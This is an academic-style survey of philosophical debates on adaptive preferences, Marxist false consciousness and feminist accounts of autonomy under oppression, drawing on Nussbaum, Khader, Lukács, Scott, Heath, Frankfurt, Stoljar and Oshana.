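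Adaptation creates a problem for both positions. Ingrid Robeyns points out in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that if a community chooses its own list, people who have learned to expect little may leave off the things they lack. A group of women who have never known anyone to go to university might not think to include higher education. Philosophers can avoid this problem by writing the list themselves, but then they have to explain why their judgement should count for more than the judgement of the people concerned. Robeyns adds that even with a good list, a girl may have a real opportunity to stay at school and turn it down because she believes that school is not for people like her. If policymakers look only at capabilities, they will treat her refusal as a free choice that everyone should respect. Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, complains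 that theorists use adaptation as a major argument for the capability approach but rarely discuss the problems it creates for that approach.

Nussbaum tried to make the list less controversial by following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens with different religions and philosophies could share political principles without agreeing on what makes a life good. From the late 1990s she presented her capabilities in the same way, as political guarantees. Terlazzo thinks that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences did not change to match and remained perfectionist, meaning that it relied on an objective account of the human good.

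Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect. A state fails to show primary recognition respect if it forces people to live against their convictions, and fails to show secondary recognition respect if it refuses to treat them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum secures the first kind by offering capabilities without imposing functionings. But she holds that a habituated preference against an item on her list of central capabilities should not count in social choice, while an equally habituated preference for it should. A woman might, for example, choose genital cutting after long reflection because she finds uncut genitals ugly. Terlazzo argues that a state following Nussbaum might let her go ahead if she is an adult, but it would be telling her that her considered conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

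The argument depends on what it takes to have a capability. Nussbaum says that a literate person has an "internal capability" to read, and has the full, or "combined", capability once she also has access to books. Terlazzo argues that for many items on the list of capabilities, the internal part must include values. Someone brought up to think only of himself cannot really care for others, even if he lives among them. If so, a person cannot freely decline an item until she appreciates its value, and by then her values no longer conflict with the list. A woman who grew up without schools and thinks education worthless for women could therefore lose her adaptive preference only by giving up that opinion. On one reading of Nussbaum, a woman who went to good schools could hold the same opinion and have the state respect it, and this difference in treatment would insult the first woman, who is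 already deprived.

Terlazzo argues convincingly against a rule that would permanently discount the first woman's opinion. But she moves too quickly from being *able* to value something to actually valuing it. Someone who leaves a religion may understand what others find in worship, and could have gone on finding it there himself, yet now think it worthless. He still has the capability to worship. If Nussbaum requires only this much, a person can have every capability on the list and reject some of them.

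Terlazzo suggests treating preferences as adaptive if people would be highly unlikely to want them after reflection in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's would then guide judgments about what such circumstances require, without implying that anyone's settled values are mistaken. This approach shows dissenters more respect, but somebody must still decide which circumstances count as better, and no state can stay neutral on every contested value. Terlazzo accepts that a state may sometimes have to override this respect, as when post-war Germany had to protect people threatened by neo-Nazis.

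### Flourishing instead of autonomy

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development and feminism, shares Nussbaum's view that adaptive preferences involve an objective good, but considers the way Nussbaum drew up her list elitist. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), as reproduced in LibreTexts, sets three conditions for an adaptive preference. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that did not favour that flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that did. Khader leaves flourishing fairly vague and confines it to basics such as health, because people from different cultures agree more about these than about what makes a life excellent.

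The hungry wife's preference for feeding her husband first meets the first condition, since malnutrition harms her. It meets the second if she grew up in poverty under a norm that men eat first. It meets the third if she would have wanted to eat properly had she grown up with enough food and an equal claim to it. If it meets all three, it is adaptive. The composer's later preference for philosophy fails the first condition, since philosophers can flourish.

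Khader deliberately omits from this definition any claim that the wife lacks autonomy. Outsiders who see a deprived woman as lacking autonomy can easily stop listening to her, even though she may run a market stall and plan her children's schooling with great skill. Describing her preference as bad for her casts no doubt on her general competence. Khader also presumes that people generally want their own basic flourishing, so if a woman seems to choose against it, an aid worker should expect to find an obstacle or competing need, and should expect her to welcome a change that removes it.

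Khader's third condition, however, fits awkwardly with the rest. Under it, a harmful preference does not count as adaptive if the person would also have formed it in good conditions. That answers Terlazzo's complaint about permanently suspect preferences, but malnutrition is just as harmful to someone who would choose it anywhere. The natural reason for treating her differently is that the choice is more truly her own, which is close to the idea of autonomy that Khader wanted to avoid.

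### Mistakes in diagnosis

Robeyns describes three mistakes that Khader thinks outsiders are prone to make. First, they may mistake a structural constraint for a state of mind, for example by concluding that a woman does not value paid work when no bus runs from her village to any employer. Second, they may overlook a trade-off. A mother who eats less to pay for her daughter's schoolbooks may know exactly how much her own health matters, and a woman who has her daughter's genitals cut may be protecting the girl's chance of marrying in a place where unmarried women cannot support themselves. Third, they may fail to recognise flourishing because it takes an unfamiliar form. Someone who values privacy may pity a woman who shares a crowded home with three generations of her family, though she would feel abandoned living alone.

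The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that non-disabled people make this last kind of mistake about disability, and that talk of adaptive preferences helps them make it. Many disabled people say that they are content to be disabled, and some say that they would not want a cure. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes objects to dismissing this as making the best of a bad situation. Whether their contentment is an adaptation to something bad depends on whether disability is bad for them, which is what their testimony is about. Someone who discounts the testimony because they assume disability is bad is arguing in a circle. In the past, people could have explained away the contentment of gay men and lesbians in the same way, by assuming that such a life must be a misfortune.

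Her argument is a serious problem for any definition that begins with an objective account of flourishing, including Khader's. An observer who counts hearing as a basic good will find the first condition already met in the case of anyone born deaf. Khader's deliberate vagueness helps here, since a deaf person can be healthy, educated and surrounded by friends. But the argument does not require anyone to accept every report of contentment. If a disabled man says he is satisfied with a care home that leaves him unwashed, an observer can point to dirt and sores, which are evidence against the home that does not rest on prejudice about his impairment. In the deaf person's case, there may be nothing to point to except the deafness.

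### Deliberating with the people concerned

Because outsiders make these mistakes, Khader does not want them to act on a diagnosis alone. In her deliberative perfectionist approach, a development worker who suspects that people have adaptive preferences first talks with them to understand how the preferences affect their basic flourishing. If there is still good reason for concern, they discuss it and look for a way to change things together. With the hungry wife, the worker might learn that the husband does heavy labour, that the family's income depends on him, and that the wife would eat more if there were more food. They might then plan for a food supplement or a second wage, with no attempt to change her mind. Robeyns mentions Ina Conradie's work with women in a South African township as a similar use of deliberation.

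Robeyns warns against overcorrecting in either direction. In the development literature, Clark found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt in this way, so workers who expect adaptive preferences everywhere will often be wrong, but they will miss some real ones if they never look. Deliberation reduces both risks, provided that people can speak freely. A wife whose husband sits in on the meeting may defend the present arrangement for reasons unrelated to her preferences, and people may tell a worker who controls the food supplements whatever seems likely to get them some.

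Sometimes the conversation itself does harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that "preference" covers beliefs, choices, desires and values, which need different treatment. Information may correct a false belief about nutrition, and a woman may gladly abandon a choice once she has a better option. Values are harder to change because people build their identities around them, and trying to change them can cause lasting inner conflict and leave a person less able to act. Psychologists call some values sacred, meaning that people regard them as infinitely important and feel that merely weighing them against something else violates them. If the wife holds it sacred that men eat first, asking her to weigh that rule against her own health may distress her and achieve nothing. More food in the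 house could let her eat enough without breaking the rule.

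## What did Marxists mean by false consciousness?

The phrase "false consciousness" entered Marxism in a private letter and originally described intellectuals, not workers. Friedrich Engels wrote the letter, *Engels to Franz Mehring* (1893), to a socialist historian ten years after Karl Marx's death. In it he admitted that he and Marx had traced political, legal and philosophical ideas back to economic facts but had said too little about how people arrive at those ideas. He then described a thinker who takes over the ideas of earlier thinkers, believes that pure reasoning led him to his conclusions, and does not know what is really driving him. If he did know, Engels wrote, his thinking would not be ideological.

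Engels thought, for example, that Adam Smith's refutation of the mercantilists, who had favoured restricting trade, reflected a change in the economy, whereas people regarded it as a victory of correct thinking over error. If correct thinking had been enough, he joked, two medieval kings could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

Engels's thinker is mistaken about why he holds a view, but the view itself may be true or false. Smith, for example, could have been right about trade. Engels's account resembles Colburn's idea that adaptation works by covert influence. The philosopher Raymond Geuss later developed it into a test of whether we would keep a belief after learning why we hold it.

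McCarney (2005), in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, points out that Marx never used the phrase and that Engels used it explicitly only in this letter. Engels left the idea out of his published works, and soon after writing the letter he asked another correspondent not to weigh each word of a letter too carefully. Later writers also changed the meaning. Engels meant an individual's lack of insight into their own thinking, whereas later writers usually mean an illusion that many people share.

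### Three ideas that later writers combined

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in 1796 for a science of ideas that would improve society through education. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), he wrote of "a false and blind consciousness" that leads people away from reason, and offered ideology as the remedy. Marx took notes on his work in 1844. Soon afterwards Marx and Engels wrote the manuscripts known as *The German Ideology*, in which they mocked German philosophers who hoped to free people by correcting their ideas. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, argues that by "ideology" they meant this exaggerated faith in the power of ideas. On his reading, they thought the organisation of production kept workers in servitude, whatever the workers believed.

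The same manuscripts contain a sentence that many readers take to show the opposite. Marx and Engels wrote that the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas, because the class that controls material production also controls intellectual production. Roberts thinks this describes something more ordinary than employers filling workers' heads with their own opinions. The ruling class controls the printing presses, libraries and universities, while censorship, illiteracy and exhausting work keep most other people from publishing anything. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, reads more into the passage and finds two gaps. Owning factories does not automatically give a class control over books and schools, and controlling books and schools does not guarantee that anyone will believe what is in them. Baumann gives the example of an absolute monarch,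 who has power over the court musicians but does not usually direct their music.

In another passage, Marx and Engels wrote that each new ruling class has to present its own interest as everyone's common interest. They also mentioned this class's illusion about itself, so the people with false beliefs here are primarily the rulers. Showing that the people they rule share the illusion would require a further argument, and Baumann does not find one in Marx.

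Each of these ideas can apply without the others, as the case of Thomas Malthus, an economist Marx despised, shows. *How Are Ideologies False?* (Leiter, 2024) recounts Malthus's argument that relief for the poor would only increase the population and so undo any benefit. Malthus may not have known what drew him to this conclusion, which would be the error that Engels described. Publishers may have spread it because it suited landlords, which would make it a ruling idea. A labourer may have concluded from it that nobody could do anything about his hunger, which would be an error about his interests. But a labourer who could not read might never have heard of Malthus, and one who had might have thought the argument was nonsense.

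### Mistakes about ends and mistakes about means

Scholars disagree about whether Marx thought an ideology had to be false. In 1859 Marx wrote of the ideological forms in which people become conscious of social conflict and fight it out. McCarney takes this as evidence that he used the word for true and false ideas alike. Leiter thinks that ideologies in Marx's critical sense always contain some false central belief. McCarney has the better case about the word, since Marx also referred to the ideological superstructure of the proletariat without meaning it as a criticism. But Marx plainly thought that poor people and their allies made damaging mistakes, and Leiter explains clearly what kind of mistakes these were.

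Leiter distinguishes people's intrinsic interests, such as adequate food, shelter and leisure, from their extrinsic interests, which are the means to those ends. He argues that Marx was mostly concerned with mistakes about means. The peasants and urban workers who fought in the French Revolution knew that they were badly off under the monarchy. In Marx's view, they wrongly thought that property rights and political liberties would free them, when these mainly helped people who already had money and education. Malthus also acknowledged that the poor were miserable, but told them that their misery was necessary.

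A mistake of this kind does not change what a person fundamentally wants. A worker who wrongly thinks that no other economic system could feed his family better is much like the walker who does not know that the bridge is unstable. A critic can therefore correct the worker without telling him what to want, but only if the critic is right about economics. A Soviet peasant who doubted in 1930 that his family would eat better under collective farming understood his interests more clearly than the officials who thought him backward.

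Leiter allows for mistakes about ends as well. Hardly anyone fails to notice that they need food, but Marx also thought that human beings need to make things for their own sake, and someone who has spent forty years earning a wage may not realise it. Their preference for higher pay over more creative work would then look much like an adaptive preference. Anyone who called it mistaken would have to explain, as capability theorists do, how outsiders know what someone needs. Leiter mentions two possible answers. Human nature may fix what people need regardless of what they want, or their real interests may be whatever they would want if they knew more. He is sympathetic to Marx's view that people need creative work but does not try to defend it.

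### Lenin, Lukács and the party

Strikes had spread across Russia in the 1890s, so the workers Lenin discussed in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902) had not accepted their lot. Lenin worried that workers left to themselves would develop only "trade union consciousness". They would form unions, fight their employers and press for labour laws, but they would not see that their interests conflicted with the whole political and social system. He held that educated members of the propertied classes had worked out socialist theory, and that socialists would have to bring it to the workers from outside.

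Lenin held that the only choice was between bourgeois and socialist ideology, and that turning away from socialist ideology even slightly strengthened the bourgeois one. He thought bourgeois ideology would win by default because it was older and more fully developed, and its supporters had far more means of spreading it.

Roberts defends a good deal of this. People who work sixty hours a week for very little have plenty of grievances but hardly any time to study how society might be reorganised. Lenin thought workers were capable of such study. He wanted them to read whatever intellectuals read, and noted that many already did. He also pointed out that employers and the police would not keep their distance from workers even if socialists did so on principle. Roberts stresses that fighting for socialism would endanger workers' jobs, homes and even lives, though socialism might serve most of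 them in the end. He therefore describes false consciousness as the gap between what people want and what would serve the liberation of their class.

On that description, a person can have false consciousness without making any mistake. A worker may understand what a revolution could achieve and still prefer a small rise now to the risk of prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is not in itself irrational to put the short term first, or one's own interests before the group's. Lenin's rule about the two ideologies makes this easy to overlook, because it places any worker who disagrees with the socialists on the employers' side. Later Marxists came to treat the correct party line as class consciousness and any deviation from it as false consciousness.

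The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács turned this practice into a theory in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He contrasted what workers actually thought with the consciousness he imputed to them as a class. *Reification of Consciousness* quotes a definition of this imputed consciousness as the thoughts and feelings people would have if they could completely grasp their situation and the interests arising from it. A survey could not refute a claim about class consciousness in this sense, even if every worker rejected the claim.

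Lukács's idea resembles the hypothetical consent of Enoch's unconscious patient, but there is much less evidence to support it. The patient has lived by her religion for years, which is good evidence of what she would say about a transfusion. Nobody has met a worker who fully understands society, so anyone who wants to know what such a worker would think has to rely on their own theory of society. In practice, the Communist Party supplied the theory. Lukács said that the party must be "the primary incarnation of the realm of freedom". Isaiah Berlin warned that reasoning of this general kind lets rulers coerce people in the name of their real selves.

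Roberts worries about two habits of mind he finds in Lukács. Activists may forget that people want freedom so that they can get on with their own lives. They may also treat the right course of action as obvious, so that a comrade who hesitates seems to lack courage when he has merely judged the situation differently. Suther defends Lukács in *Marxism as Idealism?*, objecting that Roberts leaves each person with only a private interest in ending domination and no general reason to resist it. This objection has some force when a worker would gain by crossing a picket line. But if he does anything wrong, it is letting his colleagues down, and he may understand his own interests perfectly well.

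Lukács himself later became less confident. In the book's *Preface to the New Edition, 1967*, he emphasised that his writings of the period had been experimental. He also conceded that only a miracle could turn imputed consciousness, as he had presented it, into revolutionary action.

### Consent, needs and power

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom the fascists imprisoned in 1926, developed a different account in his prison notebooks. He used "hegemony" to mean a ruling class's leadership of other classes with their consent as well as by force. As Roberts explains it, the ruling class secures consent, or at least resignation, as long as it provides, or seems to provide, fairly steady material gains and buys the support of groups that might otherwise stand aside. Gramsci also mentioned the prestige of the rulers, the press, and even architecture and street names. Baumann complains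 that these factors form no clear pattern and that Gramsci never explained how they produce voluntary agreement. Material gains, at least, can produce it without any illusion, because workers whose wages rise every year have a fairly good reason to put up with their employers.

Gramsci thought that a worker often has two conflicting outlooks. One is implicit in what he does alongside other workers, and the other is one he has absorbed uncritically from the past and repeats when he speaks. He might therefore tell an interviewer that employers deserve their profits, then join a strike the following week. He would be sincere, in a way, both times, so his words alone would be a poor guide to what he accepts.

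By the 1960s many workers in rich countries owned cars and televisions. Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists influenced by Marx, argued that this comfort had become a means of control. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he called needs false if particular social interests impose them on people and they perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He thought that most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest were false in this sense, even if satisfying them made people happy. In his view, only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, had an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

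Baumann objects that neither Marcuse nor his colleagues justified the standards behind such criticism, but Marcuse did at least address who decides which needs are true. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only in the last analysis, once they are free from indoctrination and manipulation and can give their own answer. He also said that no tribunal could justly claim the right to decide for them. On this view, nobody can settle the matter now. If people are not yet free enough for us to believe them when they say they need a bigger car, we have the same reason to doubt them when they say they don't.

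The political theorist Steven Lukes reformulated the problem in terms of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). An employer exercises power openly when he refuses a pay claim and wins the dispute. He exercises it less visibly when he keeps pay off the agenda, so that nobody can make the claim. Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful shape what people want so that no grievance arises. The employees would then never think of asking for more, because they would regard their present pay as natural or deserved.

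To show that this has happened, we need to know what the employees would otherwise have wanted. Lukes said their real interests are what they would choose under relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of the employer's power. Baumann finds this circular, since we can't tell when people are free of someone's power over their wants until we know which wants that power has shaped. Lukes suggested looking at moments when people get a chance to leave a subordinate position, and he mentioned low-caste Indians who converted to religions that preached equality. Their conversions are good evidence that they didn't think they deserved their rank. But people who take the first chance to escape may have wanted to escape all along, which makes the conversions awkward evidence for the third dimension of power.

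### What makes useful illusions spread?

A central objection in Michael Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996) is that Marxists often say an illusion exists because it benefits the ruling class, without showing how the benefit produces the illusion. Even if many workers believe that anyone can get rich through hard work, and this belief helps to keep the factories running, that may not be why they believe it. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, since natural selection connects the benefit to the organ. Rosen argued that Marxists often had no comparable process and instead treated society as if it were an organism that maintains itself.

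Sometimes the process is easy to find. If newspaper owners dismiss editors who sympathise with unions, most of the remaining papers will be hostile to unions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that thinkers produce ideas fairly freely and society then filters them, so that the ideas which suit the existing order survive. He also argued that we can have good evidence for such an explanation before we know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. He is right, but the naturalists had a very regular pattern to explain. Nearly every animal they examined was well fitted to its surroundings, whereas workers' beliefs fit their employers' needs so unreliably that employers have had to deal with unions, strikes and socialist parties.

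Filtering also explains what people read and hear better than what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disadvantaged people tend to see less of the elite media, spend less time in education and trust experts less. So if schools and newspapers spread the ideas of the ruling class, they should affect that class most.

The powerful may be especially prone to illusions that harm them. People who depend on a ruler have good reason to flatter him, so he hears little bad news. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote that slaveholders never learned to control their passions or to pursue a reasoned policy, because they never encouraged the people around them to speak frankly. A slaveholder's belief that his slaves are content suits him, but it may also stop him from noticing that they are about to revolt.

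### Do subordinate classes hold the dominant ideas?

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner denied that subordinate classes had generally absorbed the beliefs of their rulers. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), they argued that under feudalism and early capitalism these beliefs mainly held the ruling class together, for example by supporting rules of marriage and inheritance that kept family property intact. On their account, most other people went along with the social order because they had to earn a living.

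The political scientist James Scott found something similar when he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. Poor villagers were polite to rich landowners in public but ridiculed them in private, and they resisted in small ways such as petty theft and working slowly. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say behind their backs the "hidden transcript". An observer who hears only the public transcript will mistake what Kuran calls preference falsification for agreement.

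Scott distinguished two versions of the theory of false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinate people believe that the social order is just, while in the thin version they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejected the thick version and doubted the thin one too, since people can imagine a hierarchy reversed or abolished even if they have never seen it happen. Oppressed people in many societies have said that the last shall be first. They also use the rulers' ideals to make demands. A tenant who tells his landlord that a generous man would forgive the debt need not believe that there should be landlords.

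Elster called it a massive fact of history that the values and beliefs of subjects tend to support the rule of the dominant group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the only evidence for this supposed fact is that subjects are not generally in open revolt. But false consciousness was meant to explain why subjects don't revolt, so their failure to revolt can't also be the evidence for it.

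This is a strong reply to anyone who infers what people believe from the fact that they obey. It does not show that sincere acceptance is rare, which would take separate evidence, such as psychologists' experiments on system justification. Scott's evidence is also limited because a villager who ridicules a landowner may resent that man's meanness without objecting to landowning, and may sincerely believe that his own wife should obey him. A hidden transcript also requires a place where people can talk unobserved by their superiors. Scott allowed that people might absorb the dominant ideas if their superiors kept them isolated from one another and under constant observation. A wife who seldom talks to other women without her husband present may be closer to that exception than to the villagers.

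### The cost of striking alone

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in the sixteenth century why whole nations obey a single tyrant whom they could easily overpower. He blamed custom, public entertainments and the rewards a tyrant gives the few who help him rule. Roberts replies that the puzzle depends on treating a nation as one person. The subjects could all withdraw their obedience together, but none of them can bring down the tyrant alone, and those who serve him help him dominate other people.

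Joseph Heath applied the same sort of reasoning to theories of ideology in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-Defeating Behavior* (2000). People can end up with a result that none of them wants even though each of them acts sensibly, so a theorist who sees them putting up with a bad arrangement should not assume that they are deluded. Suppose that a factory has 100 workers and that a strike succeeds if at least 60 join it. A successful strike wins a rise worth 10 to every worker, including those who stayed at work. Each striker loses 3 in wages and, if the strike fails, another 5 because the employer punishes them. One worker then faces these results:

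| | Fewer than 59 others strike | Exactly 59 others strike | 60 or more others strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| She joins | −8 | 7 | 7 |
| She keeps working | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If all 100 workers went on strike, each would gain 7, whereas they gain nothing if nobody does. But a worker does better by joining only if exactly 59 others strike, because only then does her choice decide whether the strike succeeds. If the strike is equally likely to succeed or fail when her choice makes no difference, she should join only if she thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the outcome depends on her. In a factory of 100 people, the chance will usually be far smaller. So the workers may all dislike their employer, want the rise and fully understand the table, and still not strike.

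Workers do sometimes strike, so they must care about more than these sums. Roberts points out that movements for liberation have to raise the social penalty for going along with the powerful, and that words like "scab" and "bootlicker" help them do it. Suppose a worker who stays at work loses 4 through her colleagues' contempt. She would then get 6 by working through a successful strike, which is less than the 7 she would get by joining. But if the strike fails without her, she loses 4 by working and would have lost 8 by joining. Her best choice now depends on what she expects the others to do.

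False beliefs can therefore keep her at work even if she has no illusions about her employer. She may think that her colleagues are content, or that strikes never succeed, and they may think the same. Kuran argues that false beliefs of this kind helped make the revolutions of 1989 a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jacob Barrett's suggestion that critics of ideology could help people in this position, for instance by pointing out possibilities they have discounted. In the factory, holding a secret vote and announcing the result might be enough.

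Heath's explanation works better for strikes and revolts, where it is dangerous to act alone, than for the secret ballot, where people can oppose the powerful without much risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suburban commuter who votes for a candidate because the candidate praises car culture and promises to cut public transport. The cuts will put more cars on the commuter's route to work. Nobody would punish him for voting the other way, and he still wants a quick drive to work, but he enjoys hearing a politician approve of how he lives.

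## How do feminist philosophers explain consent to one's own subordination?

The factory workers who won't strike alone still want the pay rise. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a case that is harder to explain, a wife who defers to her husband in everything and has no wish to stop. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, has sex whenever he is in the mood, and willingly moves to another city so he can take a more attractive job. She doesn't defer in exchange for concessions from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Hill's description, in which she tends not to form her own interests and values, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

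Paul Benson's 1991 example is an eighteen-year-old student who does very well in her studies, has many friends and leads a busy life. She regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Unlike the wife, she has plenty of interests of her own and isn't content.

Feminist philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether women who consent to their own subordination without being forced are choosing autonomously. Most of them want a relational theory of autonomy, which takes account of how upbringing, relationships and social position shape people. They disagree about how much of the social world the definition of autonomy should include.

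### How a norm becomes a standard

Ann Cudd calls such wants "deformed desires." She writes that oppressed people "come to desire that which is oppressive to them" and turn away from goods, and even needs, that they would otherwise want.

In Cudd's account, such desires depend on believing a false ideology. The student has learned from the fashion industry to tie a woman's worth to her appearance, and she has met the idea so often that it seems a natural fact. She applies this standard to herself and finds that she falls short. Her hours in front of the mirror then make sense as a fairly efficient way to meet it. Neither better information about hair products nor clearer thinking about means and ends would help her, because the mistake is in the standard itself.

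Internalised oppression describes the student better than adaptive preference does, although many writers use the two terms together. The fox gave up on grapes it couldn't reach, but the student could probably spend less time on her looks if she chose to, so it is not obvious that she has adapted to the lack of anything.

The wife's case may be different again. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, recalls suggesting that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them less than they should. A wife who did not know she was entitled to refuse might change once somebody told her, but one who already knew and thought it hardly mattered would learn nothing from being told.

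### Reflection and endorsement

On a procedural account, a preference is autonomous if it passes the right kind of reflection, whatever its content. People have attitudes towards their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version of the account, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it at this higher level. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife in Hill's example seems to pass this test easily, since she has no mixed feelings about her role. The student might do worse if part of her resented the hours she spends on her looks. Her resentment would then make her less autonomous, which is odd, since it might one day free her.

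Frankfurt's test also depends only on how a person's mind is arranged now. Someone would pass even if a hypnotist had implanted both her wish to defer and her wholehearted approval of it. John Christman therefore considers how the desire developed. In his earlier work, a desire was authentic if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. In his later work, it is authentic if she can reflect competently and would not be alienated from the desire if she thought about how it came about. That is, she would neither disapprove of the desire nor feel bad about it.

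Benson objects that the student would pass Christman's earlier test *because* the norm goes so deep. If someone had shown her at thirteen how magazines were teaching her to judge herself, she would probably have been grateful for the teaching. The later test has the same weakness, since she would review the history of her desire using standards she got from that history.

Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with a violent husband because her religion forbids divorce. Friedman counts her choice to stay as autonomous if reflection shows that these religious norms are what she really cares about, even though staying may reduce her future autonomy. She warns, however, that choices made under such pressure are less likely to reveal what someone cares about. Friedman also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A woman who deliberately chooses subservience can meet the threshold for autonomy,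 but she is less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

Procedural theorists can still conclude that oppression has damaged someone's autonomy if it has damaged her ability to reflect. Christman gives the example of a woman who had no education, was punished for showing curiosity about other ways of life, and has the skills for only one role. Diana Meyers thinks autonomy consists in using a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, and that girls' upbringing may strengthen their skills of self-discovery while weakening the others. In discussing genital cutting, she favours education programmes that exercise women's imagination but let them reach their own conclusions, for example by asking them to picture the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture.

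The verdict on the wife in Hill's example is therefore less certain than it looks. Someone who hardly forms values of her own may never have done the reflecting that Friedman and Christman require. But if she has read widely, considered leaving, and decided that a wife's wishes really do matter less, a procedural theory gives no grounds for objection.

### Self-worth and answering for oneself

Benson concluded that reasoning well is not enough for autonomy. He described an excitable woman, given to emotional outbursts in public, whose husband, a doctor, decides that she is unstable and treats her accordingly. She trusts him, and the medical opinion of the day supports him, so she comes to believe it too and ends up helpless and disoriented. Her ability to reason is intact, and she had good grounds to trust the people who convinced her that nobody should trust her judgement. Benson holds that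 she lacks autonomy because she no longer sees herself as competent to answer for what she does. If the deferential wife has lost the same sense of her own worth, she lacks autonomy as well.

For Westlund, an autonomous person must be ready to answer critics who ask her to justify the commitments she acts on. Suppose a friend asks the wife why she gave up her job to move. If every answer comes down to what her husband thinks best, she is giving his reasons and has none of her own. Westlund thinks a person this deferential will almost certainly fail this requirement. But she also imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. Only one of them will listen and reply to objections, and Westlund counts her as autonomous even if no argument ever changes her mind.

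These tests are stricter than Frankfurt's, but someone who confidently believes in an oppressive norm can still pass them. Natalie Stoljar makes this point about the student, who may think herself quite competent to answer for her conduct by the fashion industry's standards because she believes they properly apply to her. Embracing a norm can even give people the confidence to defend it well.

### Limits on what a person may want

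A substantive account makes autonomy depend partly on values. Benson's is weakly substantive, since it requires a certain attitude to oneself but does not rule out any particular choice. Strongly substantive accounts rule out some choices. Stoljar begins from what she calls the feminist intuition, that a preference cannot be autonomous if oppressive norms of femininity influenced it. *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee 2022) examines her defence of it, which draws on Kristin Luker's study of women who could easily get contraception, took risks without it, and later had abortions. Some had absorbed the idea that a decent woman doesn't plan for sex, or that pregnancy proves a woman's worth. Stoljar argues that they would pass the usual procedural tests but still lacked autonomy, because they had internalised a false idea and so could not see that it was false.

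Hill and Anita Superson think the mistake is a moral one. On their view, a person who chooses subservience fails to treat herself as an equal, and so does not choose autonomously. Susan Babbitt adds that better information may not cure the problem, and that the wife may need something more like a conversion. If being inferior to men is part of who she takes herself to be, she would choose deference even if she knew every fact and could vividly imagine the alternatives.

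Elizabeth Sperry doubts that Stoljar reads Luker's evidence correctly. Men in the 1960s often wanted proof that a woman could have children, and women had strong economic reasons to marry. A woman who risked pregnancy might therefore have been responding to men's beliefs about fertility without sharing them. Another of Luker's interviewees had stopped using contraception because being the responsible one spoiled her enjoyment of sex, which sounds more like protest than submission. As Lee notes, Sperry's objection challenges Stoljar's diagnosis of the women but does not refute the definition, since some of them may really have absorbed the norm.

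Lee raises a different problem. A man brought up to believe that a husband should dominate his wife, and hit her if necessary, has also absorbed a false norm and cannot see that it is false. Under Stoljar's test, he is no more autonomous than a woman who has learned to obey. Lee finds this implausible because the man's position gives him far more control over his life than the woman's gives her. He does have more control, but the test concerns whose values a person acts on, and in that respect the two may well be alike. Anyone who thinks the husband's extra power makes him more autonomous needs a different kind of theory.

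### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana argues that people are autonomous only if they have actual power and authority over the choices that shape their lives. She says that the deferential wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". The same is true of a contented slave. Oshana also describes a woman living under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with a male relative. Even if she sincerely endorses these rules, others control her life. A newly released prisoner, by contrast, is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison.

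The table compares what these theories imply about the wife, and what would have to be different for each to give the opposite answer.

| | What autonomy requires | Is the wife autonomous? | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wholehearted identification with her desires | Yes | Mixed feelings about deferring |
| Friedman | Acting on what reflection shows she cares about | Yes, if she has reflected, but to a lower degree | Finding that she cares more about something else |
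| Christman | Competent reflection, and no alienation from the desire in view of its history | Yes, on the same condition | Resenting how she learned to defer |
| Benson | Seeing herself as fit to answer for her conduct | Probably not | Trust in her own judgement |
| Westlund | Readiness to answer critics | Almost certainly not | Defending her deference with reasons of her own |
| Stoljar, Superson | No reliance on oppressive norms, or no choice of subservience | No | Ceasing to think that her wishes matter less |
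| Oshana | Real power over the main parts of her life | No | An equal say at home, even if she doesn't want it |

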